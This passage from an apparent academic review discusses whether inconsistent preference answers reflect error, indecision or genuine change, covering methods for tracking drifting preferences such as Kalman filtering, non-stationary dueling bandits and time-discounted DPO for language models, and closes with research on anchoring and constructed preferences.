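Difficulty may also explain less of the difference in stability between kinds of moral question than between cases of one kind. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* compared judgements about sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to harm some people to save others, with answers to two questionnaires about morality, and found all three about equally stable. A 2022 Imperfect Cognitions blog post on related research, *how stable are moral judgments*, also reports no evidence that the difficulty of these dilemmas made people's judgements unstable.

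Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person made the same prediction. With one common type of model, the two agreed about 80% of the time. But when the researchers simulated people who followed one strict rule without any errors, the models still agreed only 88% or 89% of the time, so more than half of the disagreement came from fitting a model to just 60 answers. The rest could be due to people's errors or to changes in how they decided. A fairer comparison would have used simulated people with fixed weights who sometimes made mistakes.

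### Disagreement that grows with time

The time between answers should help to separate the explanations. If the official's weight stays at 0.5, two answers a week apart should disagree no more often than two answers a day apart. If her weight drifts, answers should disagree more often as the gap between them gets longer.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, tested this with a larger group. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart. Each session again had 60 questions about kidney patients, who now differed on up to eight features. Six questions appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest of these, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two with the most conflict, four favoured each.

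Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was lowest for the two easiest questions. Someone who tossed a coin in each of three sessions would average 34%, so 20% is more than half the level expected from random answers. Instability also rose with the researchers' estimate of how difficult a question was for each person. This finding is less convincing than the comparison between easy and hard questions, because the estimate relies on weights fitted to the person's other answers. Someone who answers at random will have weights close to zero, which makes every question look difficult.

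Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each session and measured how well the models of the same person agreed, after allowing for chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. In the published version, they mistakenly call this a "modest positive correlation", though they correctly conclude that disagreement increased. The effect is small, accounting for little more than 1% of the variation. The usual significance test also overstates the certainty of the result because it treats the three to ten pairs of sessions from each person as independent.

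The researchers then split people at the median on both measures, which produced four groups.

| Answers to repeated questions | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Similar | 147 | They relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Different | 49 | They relied on fewer features, after starting with more |
| Unstable | Similar | 55 | They used many features throughout |
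| Unstable | Different | 153 | They used many features, whose importance kept shifting |

The preferences of the 153 people in the last group may have changed, but errors could produce the same result. The researchers measured the shift by adding up the squared changes in the fitted importance weights from each session to the next. This total can only rise, so errors in the fitted weights add to it even if a person's real weights stay the same. People in the first two groups may have simplified their decisions because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them, and the researchers say that choices alone can't show which.

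Unstable people were also harder to predict. When the researchers trained a model on 80% of a person's answers and tested it on the rest, the error rate was 0.16 higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. With a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 0.05. This difficulty matters to anyone acting for such people, but it doesn't explain the instability. Even an elicitor who knew the official's weight was exactly 0.6 would wrongly predict her choice between A and C 17% of the time, because the test answers contain errors too.

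The best evidence of change comes from training a model on one session and testing it on later ones. For the least stable group, the model's error rate rose with the number of questions since training, whether it was trained on the first, third or fourth session. The rise was not quite significant when it was trained on the second. If people had fixed preferences and made errors at a constant rate, the model's error rate would have stayed level.

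But people who grew tired or careless would also become harder to predict. Training a model on the fourth session and testing it on the earlier ones could help to rule this out. If preferences drift, the model should predict the third session better than the first, but if people only become more careless, it should predict the first session best.

### Reversals with money at stake

Participants in the kidney studies had to choose every time, and the patients were imaginary. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, used real money and let people put off a choice. In a single sitting, 308 people saw each of 15 sets of two to four lotteries five times, without feedback. They could answer "I'm not choosing now", but if the computer drew that decision for payment, they had to choose at the end and pay a €0.50 or £0.50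 fee.

The results give some support to three readings of a reversal.

| Reading | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The person is indifferent | One ranking with ties allowed fits all 75 decisions for 26% of people, compared with 11% if ties are not allowed |
| The person is learning what she prefers | The share of people whose choices within a round fit a ranking without ties rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the last |
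| The person is undecided | In every round, 15% or 16% of people put off at least one choice, with no sign of a decline |

Even for one person, preferences that vary at random are hard to distinguish from a fixed ranking with ties. Of the 68 people whose choices passed two tests for preferences that vary at random from one choice to the next, 65 also made choices that fitted a fixed ranking with ties.

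Dohmen and Gerasimou therefore asked about the reversals directly. When someone's first and last choices from a pair of lotteries differed, the researchers showed the pair again at the end and asked which lottery the person now preferred, if either, without saying which choice had come first. People named their last choice 71% of the time and their first choice 25.5% of the time, and otherwise said they didn't know.

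If all the reversals had come from error or indifference, people should have named each choice about equally often. If some people had really changed and always named their last choice, while the others picked at random, just under half of the reversals would reflect a real change, not counting the "don't know" answers. This estimate may be too high, because people made their last choice much more recently and may simply have remembered it.

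If people do learn as they answer, an elicitor who can ask only a few questions will get their least consistent answers. In this experiment, the share of people violating transitivity fell from 25% in the first round to 12% in the last, and the average time per decision fell from 20.7 to 8.1 seconds. Practice questions might make the answers more consistent, but they use up the principal's patience and may help form the preference as well as reveal it.

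### Why well-chosen questions can miss a change

An elicitor who treats answers as final will rule out every weight above 0.5 after the official picks C over A in spring. On that assumption A can't be the best plan, so the only useful question left is "B or C?". By the time the elicitor asks it in autumn, the official's weight has moved to 0.7, and she picks B. The elicitor concludes that her weight is between 0.4375 and 0.5, recommends B and calculates that her largest possible regret is zero, but she actually loses 1.1 points.

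If the elicitor had picked a question at random, it would have had a two-in-three chance of asking her about A. She would have preferred A, contradicting her spring answer. An efficient elicitor avoids questions whose answers it predicts with confidence, but those are the questions that can reveal a change.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulated people to measure how much this matters. They compared random questions with two active learning methods, which use the answers so far to choose each question. One asks about the pair closest to a tie under the current estimate. The other, a Bayesian method, picks the pair whose answer should provide the most information about the person's weights. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions, and the researchers then tested how well the fitted weights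 predicted 1,000 other choices.

| The simulated person | How the active methods compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Switches once to different weights | With 5 features, the Bayesian method usually regained its lead. With 10 features and a late switch, both methods were often no better than random questions, or worse |
| Makes errors when comparing utilities | The Bayesian method stayed ahead even when errors were large, but the other method lost its lead |
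| Uses slightly different weights for each answer | Both methods lost their lead at almost every level of variation |
| Doesn't decide by a weighted sum of the listed features | The lead shrank as the person's rule moved further from a weighted sum |

The first three rows roughly match change, error and indecision, so the best way to choose questions depends on which of them the elicitor faces. A good Bayesian method is still worth using when the only problem is errors, but its extra computation gains almost nothing when the person's weights vary from answer to answer.

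The last row covers people who use if-then rules, combine features or consider something the elicitor has left out. Such a person may look inconsistent when she isn't. Suppose the official insists on a coverage score of at least 3 and otherwise prefers the faster plan. She will always choose B over A, which requires a weight below 0.5625. She will also prefer a plan scoring 8 for speed and 3 for coverage to B, which requires a weight above 0.5. After a few more answers of this kind, no single weight will fit them all.

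These simulations probably exaggerate how slowly a careful elicitor would recover from a change in preferences, because the fitting procedure treated old and new answers equally. A method designed for changing preferences can give recent answers more weight, but it still needs a way to tell whether a surprising answer reflects a change or a mistake.

### Asking the same question twice

The simplest check is to ask exactly the same question again. If the answers differ, something varied, whatever rule the person uses to decide. Repeating the question both within a day and across days can show whether the variation is from one answer to the next or over a longer period.

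Let p₁ be the chance that the official picks A over C in spring, and p₂ the chance that she does so in autumn. If her answers are otherwise independent, two answers from spring disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and two from autumn with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂). One answer from each season disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). If we subtract the average disagreement within a season from the disagreement between seasons, we are left with

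(p₁ − p₂)².

This is zero if neither chance has changed.

| The official | Disagreement within a season | Disagreement between seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Has a fixed weight of 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Is undecided and picks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Moves from 0.45 to 0.55 | 43% | 57% |
| Moves from 0.3 to 0.7 | 8% | 92% |

The small move in the third row would take many repeats to detect, but missing it does no harm because B is the best plan before and after it. The large move is easier to detect. If the elicitor asks "A or C?" twice in each season and the official answers C, C, A, A, her answers multiply the odds of change by 13.6 instead of 3.7. If one official in ten changes this much, the chance that she has changed rises from 29% to 60%, and A becomes the better recommendation.

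The extra questions help less if her answers on the same day aren't independent. She may remember her first answer and repeat it, or a passing mood may affect everything she says that day. An undecided official who picks a view at random each day and keeps it all day would answer C, C, A, A a quarter of the time, so the four answers would multiply the odds of change by only 3.4. To separate a mood from a lasting change, the elicitor would have to come back on a third day, and the town may need to decide before then.

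The kidney researchers made repeated questions harder to recognise by shuffling the layout and hiding them among dozens of others. Three bus plans give too few questions to hide a repeat among. The elicitor could instead ask the official to compare two invented plans, one scoring 8 for speed and 3 for coverage and the other the reverse. These tie at a weight of 0.5, just as A and C do. But this works only if she decides by a weighted sum, and repeating a question was useful because it didn't need that assumption.

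Repeats also leave room for fewer new questions. In the 404-person study, they took up 12 of the 60 questions in each session. Keswani and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers should be able to compare disagreement within sessions with disagreement between them. That could show how common real change is in decisions of this kind, which the elicitor in the bus example had to guess. An elicitor with only four questions could then use that estimate and repeat only the questions whose answers matter to the recommendation.

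### Asking about the answer

Repeating questions isn't enough to distinguish error from indecision, because the official with a weight of 0.5 and the undecided one can both split their answers evenly. If the elicitor accepts "I cannot say" and "they are equally good" as answers, the two officials can report which situation they are in. If they misuse these answers, the elicitor can try the small-improvement test on A, but this takes one more question, and errors can still make its result wrong.

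Asking an official how sure she is can help identify a change. An official whose weight has moved from 0.3 to 0.7 should be fairly confident both times, while one who is undecided or close to a tie should be unsure both times. Response times give a rough measure of confidence without an extra question, but they vary too much to classify a single answer. People also answer faster with practice, so a slow answer may only mean that the question came early.

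The elicitor could also ask the official why her answers conflict. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't rely on choices alone and need to know why people changed their answers. If the official says that a new hospital has made fast buses more important, her preference has probably changed. If she says that she misread the question, it probably hasn't. The elicitor needs to ask only when two answers conflict. However, she might invent a reason in order to seem consistent, especially if the elicitor tells her which answer came first.

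In the example where one official in ten changes, asking an official "A or C?" once more in autumn, after her first two answers conflict, is worth 0.13 points. Asking why her answers differ would be worth 0.32 if her explanation were completely reliable, because the elicitor would choose A whenever she had changed and B whenever she hadn't. If explanations are sometimes wrong, and equally often whether or not she has changed, asking for one is still better than repeating the question as long as she is right at least 72% of the time. In their follow-up, Dohmen and Gerasimou asked people which lottery they preferred, not why they had switched, so the results don't settle whether people are that accurate.

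## Following preferences that drift

The official picked C over A in spring and A over C in autumn. Because her preferences may have changed, the elicitor needs a rule for how much the spring answer should still count. Suppose it gives the spring answer a fraction γ of the autumn answer's weight. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model then puts the chance that she picks A over C at 1/(1 + γ). Her estimated weight on speed is 0.5 when γ is 1 and 0.54 when γ is 0.5, and plan B is recommended in both cases. Once γ falls below 0.37, the estimate rises above 0.5625 and the recommendation becomes A. The same answers can therefore lead to different recommendations, depending on how fast the elicitor assumes her preferences change.

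### Ways to forget

Methods are easier to compare when there are more answers. Suppose the official rates plan A out of ten every month, with a typical error of 1.6 points. Each rating then gives an estimate of her weight w with a typical error of 0.2. The weight stays at 0.3 for 20 months and then jumps to 0.7, which makes A her best plan. The last column of the table below ignores errors in her ratings, except in the final row.

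| Method | Typical error of the estimate before the jump | New answers needed before it recommends A |
|---|---|---|
| Count all answers equally | 0.04 | 39 |
| Sliding window: average the last nine answers | 0.07 | 6 |
| Discounting: each answer counts 80% as much as the one after it | 0.07 | 5 |
| Restart: discard the old answers if the last three differ from them by more than 0.3 on average | 0.04 | 3, if it notices the jump |

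A shorter window or a heavier discount would react faster, but errors in single answers would move the estimate more. With restarting, the elicitor uses its whole history until it detects a break, so single errors should matter less. But it detects this jump only 79% of the time after three answers, and about 1.5% of its checks raise a false alarm when nothing has changed. It would detect a move from 0.5 to 0.65 only 11% of the time, although that move also changes her best plan. Slow drift is even harder to detect, because no three answers differ much from the ones before. Restarting therefore suits rare, large jumps, and discounting is better for gradual change.

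Treating too much of a person's history as recent does the most harm when their tastes are changing. *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) varied the share of a viewer's history that counted as recent. Raising the share from 15% to 25% changed results across all viewers by less than about 4%. At 30%, recommendations got worse, most of all for viewers whose recent behaviour differed from their past behaviour. The paper's explanation is that a share this large no longer separates new behaviour from old.

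### A weight that takes a random walk

A state-space model describes how the preference changes, rather than only discounting the effects of the change. In the simplest version, the official's weight follows a random walk, moving up or down each month by a random amount with variance q. Each answer equals her current weight plus an error with variance r. The Kalman filter keeps an estimate of her weight and the variance P of that estimate, and updates both by repeating two steps.

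1. For each month that passes, add q to P, because her weight may have moved.
2. When she answers, move the estimate towards her answer by a fraction P/(P + r) of the difference, and reduce P to Pr/(P + r).

If the elicitor asks every m months, these steps eventually cancel out. The variance just before each question settles where P = Pr/(P + r) + mq, which gives

P = [mq + √((mq)² + 4mqr)] / 2.

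Suppose q is 0.01, so that her weight typically moves by 0.1 a month, and r is 0.04, as with the ratings above.

| How often the elicitor asks | Standard deviation just before a question | The same, if her answers had no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Every fourth month | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A longer history doesn't help. If her weight were fixed, 100 answers would reduce the standard deviation to 0.02. With drift, monthly questions bring it close to 0.16 within about four answers, and it never falls further. An elicitor that knows only that w is somewhere between 0 and 1 starts with a standard deviation of 0.29, so asking every fourth month leaves it only slightly better informed than if it had never asked. When its estimate is 0.5, recommending B costs the official an average of about 0.6 points with monthly questions and 1.2 points with questions every fourth month.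 (These figures are approximate, because a random walk can leave the range from 0 to 1 and a real weight can't.)

Asking better questions can't make up for asking rarely either, because even perfect answers every fourth month leave more uncertainty than error-prone answers every month. But if the town makes only one decision every four months, the elicitor should ask its questions just before the decision. Asking four questions then reduces the standard deviation to 0.09, compared with 0.125 if it spreads them over the four months. This assumes that her errors on the same day are independent, which they may not be.

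Once the variance has settled, the filter simply discounts older answers. With monthly questions, each answer counts 61% as much as the one after it, and with questions every fourth month, only 38% as much. The elicitor can calculate the discount from the model, but only if q and r are already known. A few answers aren't enough to estimate them, for the same reason that they aren't enough to separate change from error.

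### Dynamic regret

Dynamic regret is the usual measure of how well an elicitor keeps up with changing preferences over many choices. It compares each choice with the option that was best at that moment, while static regret compares all the choices with the single option that was best overall. If the official has a weight of 0.3 for half the year and 0.7 for the other half, B is the best plan to keep all year. Choosing it every month therefore gives a static regret of zero, even though it falls 1.1 points short of her best plan each month.

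In a dueling bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees which one the user prefers, dynamic regret over T rounds is

Σ [δₜ(x*ₜ, i) + δₜ(x*ₜ, j)] / 2,

where i and j are the options compared in round t. This is the formula for fixed preferences, except that the best option x*ₜ and the margins δₜ can now change from round to round. No round can add more than one half.

*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) presents a learner for this problem. Its two players each keep a score for every option and usually pick options with high scores. When an option wins, its score rises. In an ordinary method of this kind, an option that has lost for a long time has such a low relative score that it needs a similarly long run of wins to recover. Saha and Gupta therefore give every option a small share of the total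 score after each round, so that an option that used to lose can recover quickly when the user's preferences change.

With K options, T questions and L stretches of time, each with its own best option, the learner's dynamic regret grows in proportion to √(KLT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Saha and Gupta prove that no method can achieve a better rate in the worst case. But when there are few questions, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret, so it guarantees nothing. With ten options, five stretches and 100 questions, √(KLT) is 71 if we ignore constants, while the largest possible regret is 50. The formula falls below the maximum only after 200 questions, and the bound on average regret takes 20,000 questions to fall to 0.05 per question. With three bus plans and one change, the formula falls below the maximum after 24 questions.

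The learner also has to know L in advance. Otherwise the proven rate is L√(KT), or 158 in the same example. For gradual change, Saha and Gupta replace L with V, which takes the largest change in any pair's probability from one round to the next and sums it over all rounds. The rate is then V^(1/3)·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3). With a total change of 1, ten options and 100 questions, this is 46, barely below the maximum. A method may still perform well when its guarantee is this weak, but the theory can't rule out that it will perform badly.

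Related work assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features, as with the buses, and measures drift by the total distance the weights travel. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) points out that the best option can also change because the available options change. A new bus plan could replace A as the best choice while the official's weight stayed the same, and an elicitor that had learned her weight could recommend the new plan without asking her anything. The paper also mentions methods for handling an unknown amount of drift, including a framework in which one learner chooses options while another learns how long the first one's window should be. Comparing several windows takes many rounds, so this framework is of little use to an elicitor with ten questions.

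### Changes that matter

Counting every change is too pessimistic. If the official's weight moves back and forth between 0.45 and 0.55, B remains her best plan, and even when her best plan changes, the old one may be almost as good. Suk and Agarwal therefore count only significant shifts. An option has significant regret over a stretch of n rounds if its total shortfall from the best option is at least √(Kn). A significant shift occurs once every option has had significant regret over some stretch since the last such shift. Until then at least one option is safe, meaning a learner who had stuck with it would have lost little.

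Suk and Agarwal prove that a learner can't, in general, achieve a regret of order √(KST) without knowing S, where S now counts only the significant shifts. Their theorem covers situations in which every round has a Condorcet winner, an option that wins or ties against every other. For any number of rounds T, there is a family of such situations with three options and no significant shifts, and every method has an expected regret of at least T/8 in at least one of them.

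The proof uses a principal who ranks the options either A, B, C or C, B, A in each round, depending on a fair coin flip. The number ε is much smaller than 1/√T.

| Comparison | When she ranks A first | When she ranks C first | What the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% + ε | 50% − ε | 50% |
| B over C | 50% + ε | 50% − ε | 50% |
| A over C | 100% | 0% | 50% |

B is safe because it falls short of the best option by only ε in every round. A and C each alternate between best and worst, so choosing either loses an average of 1/4 per round. But every answer looks like a coin flip, no matter which pair the learner asks about or how often. A principal for whom A or C was the safe option, and the other two alternated, would give exactly the same answers.

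A learner who always chooses B therefore does almost perfectly with one principal and loses T/4 with each of the others. A learner who spreads its choices evenly over the three options loses about T/6 with each principal. No method can do better than that with all three principals, because its choices can't depend on which one it faces. Over 100 questions, it would lose about 17, while sticking to the safe option would lose less than 10. This doesn't contradict Saha and Gupta's result, because the ranking changes in about half of the rounds, so √(KLT) is proportional to T.

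The example satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the choice between A and C to be at least as clear as the other two. It violates the stochastic triangle inequality, which would limit A's advantage over C to 2ε, the sum of A's advantage over B and B's over C. Under that limit, A and C would be almost equally good and the switching would do no harm. Suk and Agarwal give another example that satisfies the triangle inequality but violates strong stochastic transitivity. In that example, the safe option always loses narrowly to both of the others, which take turns beating each other with certainty. The learner again sees only coin flips.

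When both conditions hold, Suk and Agarwal's method achieves the rate they sought, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing how many significant shifts there will be. Among the standard conditions on preferences, this combination is the broadest that allows such adaptation. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) replaces the Condorcet winner with a target based on average wins.

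An official who follows the Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions at every moment. If her weight jumps at random between 0.3 and 0.7, her answers to "A or C?" look like coin flips, but she picks B over either of them 57% of the time, so an elicitor with enough answers can identify B as the compromise. If the undecided official draws a new weight for each answer, she always picks the improved version of B over the old one and usually picks the old one over A, but she picks the improved one over A only 81% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require 100%. Indecision can therefore remove the guarantee an elicitor would need to track her preferences if they also drifted.

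### The price of being ready for change

Suk and Agarwal's method restarts when it detects that preferences have changed. In each round, it compares a current candidate with a random option still in contention, and it drops any option that falls too far behind. At random times it readmits the dropped options for a while to check whether they have improved. If every option has fallen too far behind at some point since the last restart, it starts again from scratch.

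They simulated ten options over 50,000 rounds, with answers that followed the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows average total regret.

| Method | No changes | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Suk and Agarwal's | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| An earlier method for changing preferences | 4,863 | 5,331 |
| A method that assumes fixed preferences | 140 | 14,142 |
| Random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

The method for fixed preferences had less than a twentieth of the regret of Suk and Agarwal's method when preferences stayed the same, but more than four times as much after four changes. Suk and Agarwal's method may have done worse on fixed preferences partly because the researchers tuned all the methods on simulations with up to 1,000 changes. Even so, an elicitor has good reason not to prepare for drift unless it expects some.

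The simulations are also far more encouraging than the theorem. Its regret bound includes a factor of log³(T). With a constant of 1, the bound allows a regret of about two million in the simulation with four changes, where the maximum regret is 25,000.

### Training language models on dated comparisons

Developers of language models have many more answers, often collected over months or years. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to direct preference optimisation, a common way of training a model on comparisons without first fitting a separate score. In this method, a reply's score is τ times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was. Son and colleagues minimise

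−Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(h),

where t is the date of a comparison, T is the present, h is the score of the preferred reply minus that of the other, and σ(h) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a gap of h. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary method. With γ = 0.95, a comparison 14 steps older than the newest one counts about half as much.

They tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat with simulated changes. In one test, two automatic scoring models labelled 10,000 pairs of replies spread over 100 time steps, with one model replacing the other partway through. When most labels changed and the switch came late, discounting predicted the current labels up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary training, because it gives recent comparisons more weight. If the switch comes at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, but with γ = 0.95 they carry 65% of the total weight.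 When preferences didn't change, the two methods did equally well.

One test gradually shifted opinions on global issues from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting older data gave correct predictions more than 60% of the time, compared with around 55% for methods that ignored time. Adding the date to each prompt made no meaningful difference.

The results are promising, though the conditions were favourable. In further tests on helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues calculated the discount from the true date of the change, which a developer wouldn't know. Their drift was also entirely artificial. In real datasets, preferences may appear to change because different people are answering, which Son and colleagues list as one cause of drift. Discounting would then make the model follow the newer raters, even if nobody had changed their mind.

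Their theory has the same limit as the Kalman filter. With n comparisons of d features and a total drift of B, the regret bound is proportional to d·B^(1/2)·n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If B is fixed, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences don't change. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n, and the bound gets worse as data accumulate. The bound improves with more data only if total drift grows more slowly than the square root of n.

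### Later methods and tests

*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) extends time-weighting to a single conversation. Its loss weights each comparison according to the turn rather than the date. It also varies how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour, since that behaviour may be a poor guide once the user has changed the request.

Retraining a model whenever someone's preferences change is slow. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead uses a model that infers the person's current utilities from a few recent comparisons in its input. The paper finds that the choices alone don't determine those utilities, and proves that adding response times does. A quick answer suggests a strong preference, but response times are only a rough guide to preference strength, so a proof that relies on a model of them may not fully apply to real users.

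Applying the same discount γ to everything can also erase preferences and constraints that should last. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual training, points out that besides weighting new preference data, developers have to decide whether safety constraints should override newer preferences and whether an old preference still applies in some contexts. A single γ can't express either decision. The town official, for example, might change her mind about speed every year but never accept a plan that leaves out the hospital.

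All of these methods learn from new answers, but people often reveal a change without restating what they want. Suppose the official says in spring that coverage matters most to her, and in autumn mentions that the new hospital has opened on a main road. Her latest statement about coverage is now out of date, and discounting older answers can't correct it because she hasn't given a newer one. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests language models on long histories in which life events change a simulated user's preferences, and later conversations mention the events but not the new preferences. All 25 models sometimes answered with the outdated preference. An elicitor with few questions has good reason to ask one after such a remark, and doing so takes less of the principal's time than asking every month.

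An assistant can also be too ready to assume that a preference has changed. In one part of *EvoArena* (2026), about 85% of the eligible preferences that simulated users hold about themselves change between one and five times. This is a good test of whether a model can keep up with changes. But a model that treated every stored preference as possibly outdated might do well on it and then pester real people, most of whose preferences may have stayed the same.

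## When the questions shape the preferences

The methods for following drift assume that preferences change for reasons outside the interview, such as a hospital opening. The interview itself can also change them. An official who has never weighed speed against coverage has to work out an answer when the elicitor asks, and that answer may depend on the wording, the examples and the earlier questions. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argued in 1993 that people often construct preferences this way. The economist Charles Plott argued in 1996 that people instead have underlying preferences and discover them through practice.

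Both views imply that a person's answers become more consistent with practice. If practice uncovers a preference that was there all along, two interviews that begin differently should still arrive at the same preference. But if answering forms the preference, the interviews may arrive at different ones, even when the answers within each are perfectly consistent.

### Choosing, pricing and rating

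Suppose one gamble offers a 90% chance of $10 and another offers a 10% chance of $90, so each pays $9 on average. Many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern, called a preference reversal, in 1971. Of their 173 participants, 127 priced the riskier gamble higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. One explanation is that people give the size of the prize more weight when they set a price.

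If the official gave speed a weight of 0.6 when choosing and 0.4 when pricing, a form that asked for comparisons would lead to plan A, and a form that asked for prices would lead to plan C. Judged by the weight from the other form, each recommendation would be 1.6 points worse than the best plan. Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal that the weight depends on the kind of question.

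Choices can also conflict with ratings. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) had 39 students make 12 choices, each from three microwave ovens, and then rate all six ovens in the study. In the first six choices, students picked an oven they later rated below another available one 60% of the time. In the last six, they did so 49% of the time. Choosing at random would produce this conflict about two-thirds of the time, or slightly less with tied ratings, so the early choices were only weakly related to the final ratings.

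### Arbitrary prices and orderly answers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball.

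Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, much like the undecided official's range of weights. If the first price falls inside the range, their answer is largely arbitrary, but they keep later answers consistent with it. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine will pay at least that for a better one. Such a person can satisfy transitivity just by remembering earlier answers.

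Practice didn't remove the effect. In a second experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant noise. Some considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others considered 50 cents, and the rest saw no price. Over nine rounds, they then named the smallest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. They asked for an average of 40 cents after considering 10 cents, 60 cents after considering 50, and 44 cents after seeing no price. All three groups raised their prices in similar proportions for longer noises, but the groups' prices didn't converge. When other students bid against each other in auctions, bids converged within each group but remained different between groups that had seen different first prices. This suggests that people construct their preferences rather than discover them, although nine rounds may be too few for people to discover what they want.

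The first price had no detectable effect on how people ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus. But an elicitor often needs to know how much of one thing a person would trade for another, and first questions can change that too. In another experiment, 59 people chose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the noise. To avoid the drink, they would accept up to 82 seconds of noise on average if the first question mentioned one minute, and up to 162 seconds if it mentioned three.

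The official's weight describes a trade-off of the same kind. Suppose she would value a point of speed at 0.71 points of coverage after one opening question and at 1.41 after another, also a factor of two. Her weight on speed would be 0.41 in the first case and 0.59 in the second, and her best plan would change from C to A.

### How large the effect is

Later studies found weaker effects. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people roll a die to set the first price and then state the smallest payment they would accept for a bottle of wine. The fifth of participants with the highest rolls asked for only 7% more than the fifth with the lowest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 2003 experiment, the top fifth offered 2.2 to 3.5 times as much as the bottom fifth across the six products.

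*One swallow doesn't make a summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) also used new experiments to urge caution about early findings, though *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013) replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. Paying people according to their answers made no clear difference. The effect was smaller when people were selling, as in the wine experiment, and larger when the first number wasn't random.

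The last result matters most for elicitors, because a principal has no reason to think the elicitor chose its questions at random. If it asks the official whether she would give up three points of coverage for one point of speed, she may take the question as a hint about what a reasonable person would accept.

### What makes preferences settle

Hoeffler and Ariely compared different kinds of experience using noises that differed in loudness, length and payment. They divided 84 students into four groups. One group read descriptions of the noises, and another also heard them. A third made easy choices between noises that differed only in payment, and a fourth made choices that involved trade-offs. All the students then made the same 45 choices and rated the noises.

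Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that facing trade-offs made preferences settle fastest, but the groups they compared didn't differ significantly in the total number of choices that contradicted the final ratings. The effect on confidence was clearer. People who had practised on easy choices were more sure of their later answers than people who had practised on hard ones. So if an elicitor asks the official how sure she is, her answer may reflect how easy the earlier questions were.

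In another study, with 182 students, making a single choice seemed to narrow the range of importance people assigned to each product feature. The reported p-value for the difference between those who chose and those who didn't is 0.055, but the usual two-sided test would give 0.11. The students were also estimating what mattered to an average student, not to themselves. None of these studies tested whether different practice would have led people to settle on different preferences, so we can't tell from them whether people constructed their preferences or discovered ones they already had.

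### Liking what one has chosen

Choosing can also change how much a person likes the options. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people valued an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, most often when their initial preferences were weak. In the early studies, people rated several items, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated them again.

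Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected in 2010 that this design can show a change when none has occurred. Suppose the official's weight is 0.6, so that A is worth 5.8 to her and C is worth 4.2, but she mistakenly rates both at 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she then picks A 83% of the time, because her choice depends on what the plans are worth to her and not on her first ratings. If her second ratings are right on average, the plan she picked will score an average of 1.06 points more than the other, although her preferences never changed.

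One remedy is to have a second group rate the items twice before choosing. The choice can't have caused any gap in that group, so only the extra gap in the first group counts as a change. Another remedy is to have people choose blindly, so that the choice reveals nothing about what they already liked. Tali Sharot and her colleagues did this with holiday destinations in 2010. People still came to prefer the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not those that a computer had chosen for them.

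### Why adaptive questions are especially exposed

Suppose the undecided official, with a range of 0.3 to 0.7, hears about a village without a bus just before the elicitor asks "A or C?". She says C and settles on a weight of 0.4, which fits her answer. When the elicitor asks "B or C?", she says C again, and the elicitor recommends C with a calculated regret of zero. If she had heard about a traffic jam instead, she might have settled on 0.6 and ended up with A. Her answers would be consistent in either interview. Over her original range, however, the regret from choosing C could reach 3.2 points, compared with at most 1.1 for B.

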